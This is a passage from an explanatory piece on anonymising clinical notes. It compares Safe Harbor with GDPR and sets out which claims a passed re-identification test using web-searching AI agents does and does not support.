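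An intruder test suits the second route because it gives the expert measurable evidence. Safe Harbor requires no such evidence, so a clinic can comply with it and still publish notes that an agent could link to a name within minutes. Publishing those notes could be lawful in Ohio even if they would count as personal data in Italy.

### Which claims a passed test supports

Suppose the clinic has tested 300 randomly chosen notes about different patients, and neither a web-searching agent nor a simulated colleague could name anyone.

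| Claim | Does the test support it? |
|---|---|
| "These attackers identified none of the 300 patients in November 2026." | Yes |
| "The rate for similar notes and attackers is probably below 1%." | Yes, if the sample was random and the attack worked on the original notes |
| "Nobody can be identified from our 10,000 notes." | No, since up to about 100 people could be |
| "The notes are anonymous under the GDPR." | Partly, as evidence about reasonably likely means |
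| "The redactor is safe for interviews and legal letters." | No |
| "The notes will stay anonymous." | No |

The fourth claim needs the most care. The test helps the clinic argue that identification is unlikely, but a regulator may also ask whether someone could single out a patient without naming her, or link several notes about her because they share the same code. The clinic should have measured both risks. It should also be able to explain why it tested against those attackers rather than, for example, an estranged husband who knows the date of every hospital visit.

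The results remain useful to others if the clinic also publishes which models carried out the attack, what background information they had, how many texts they were given, how many people they misidentified, and the date of the test. A recipient who wants to use the notes in 2028 can then repeat the test with that year's models.
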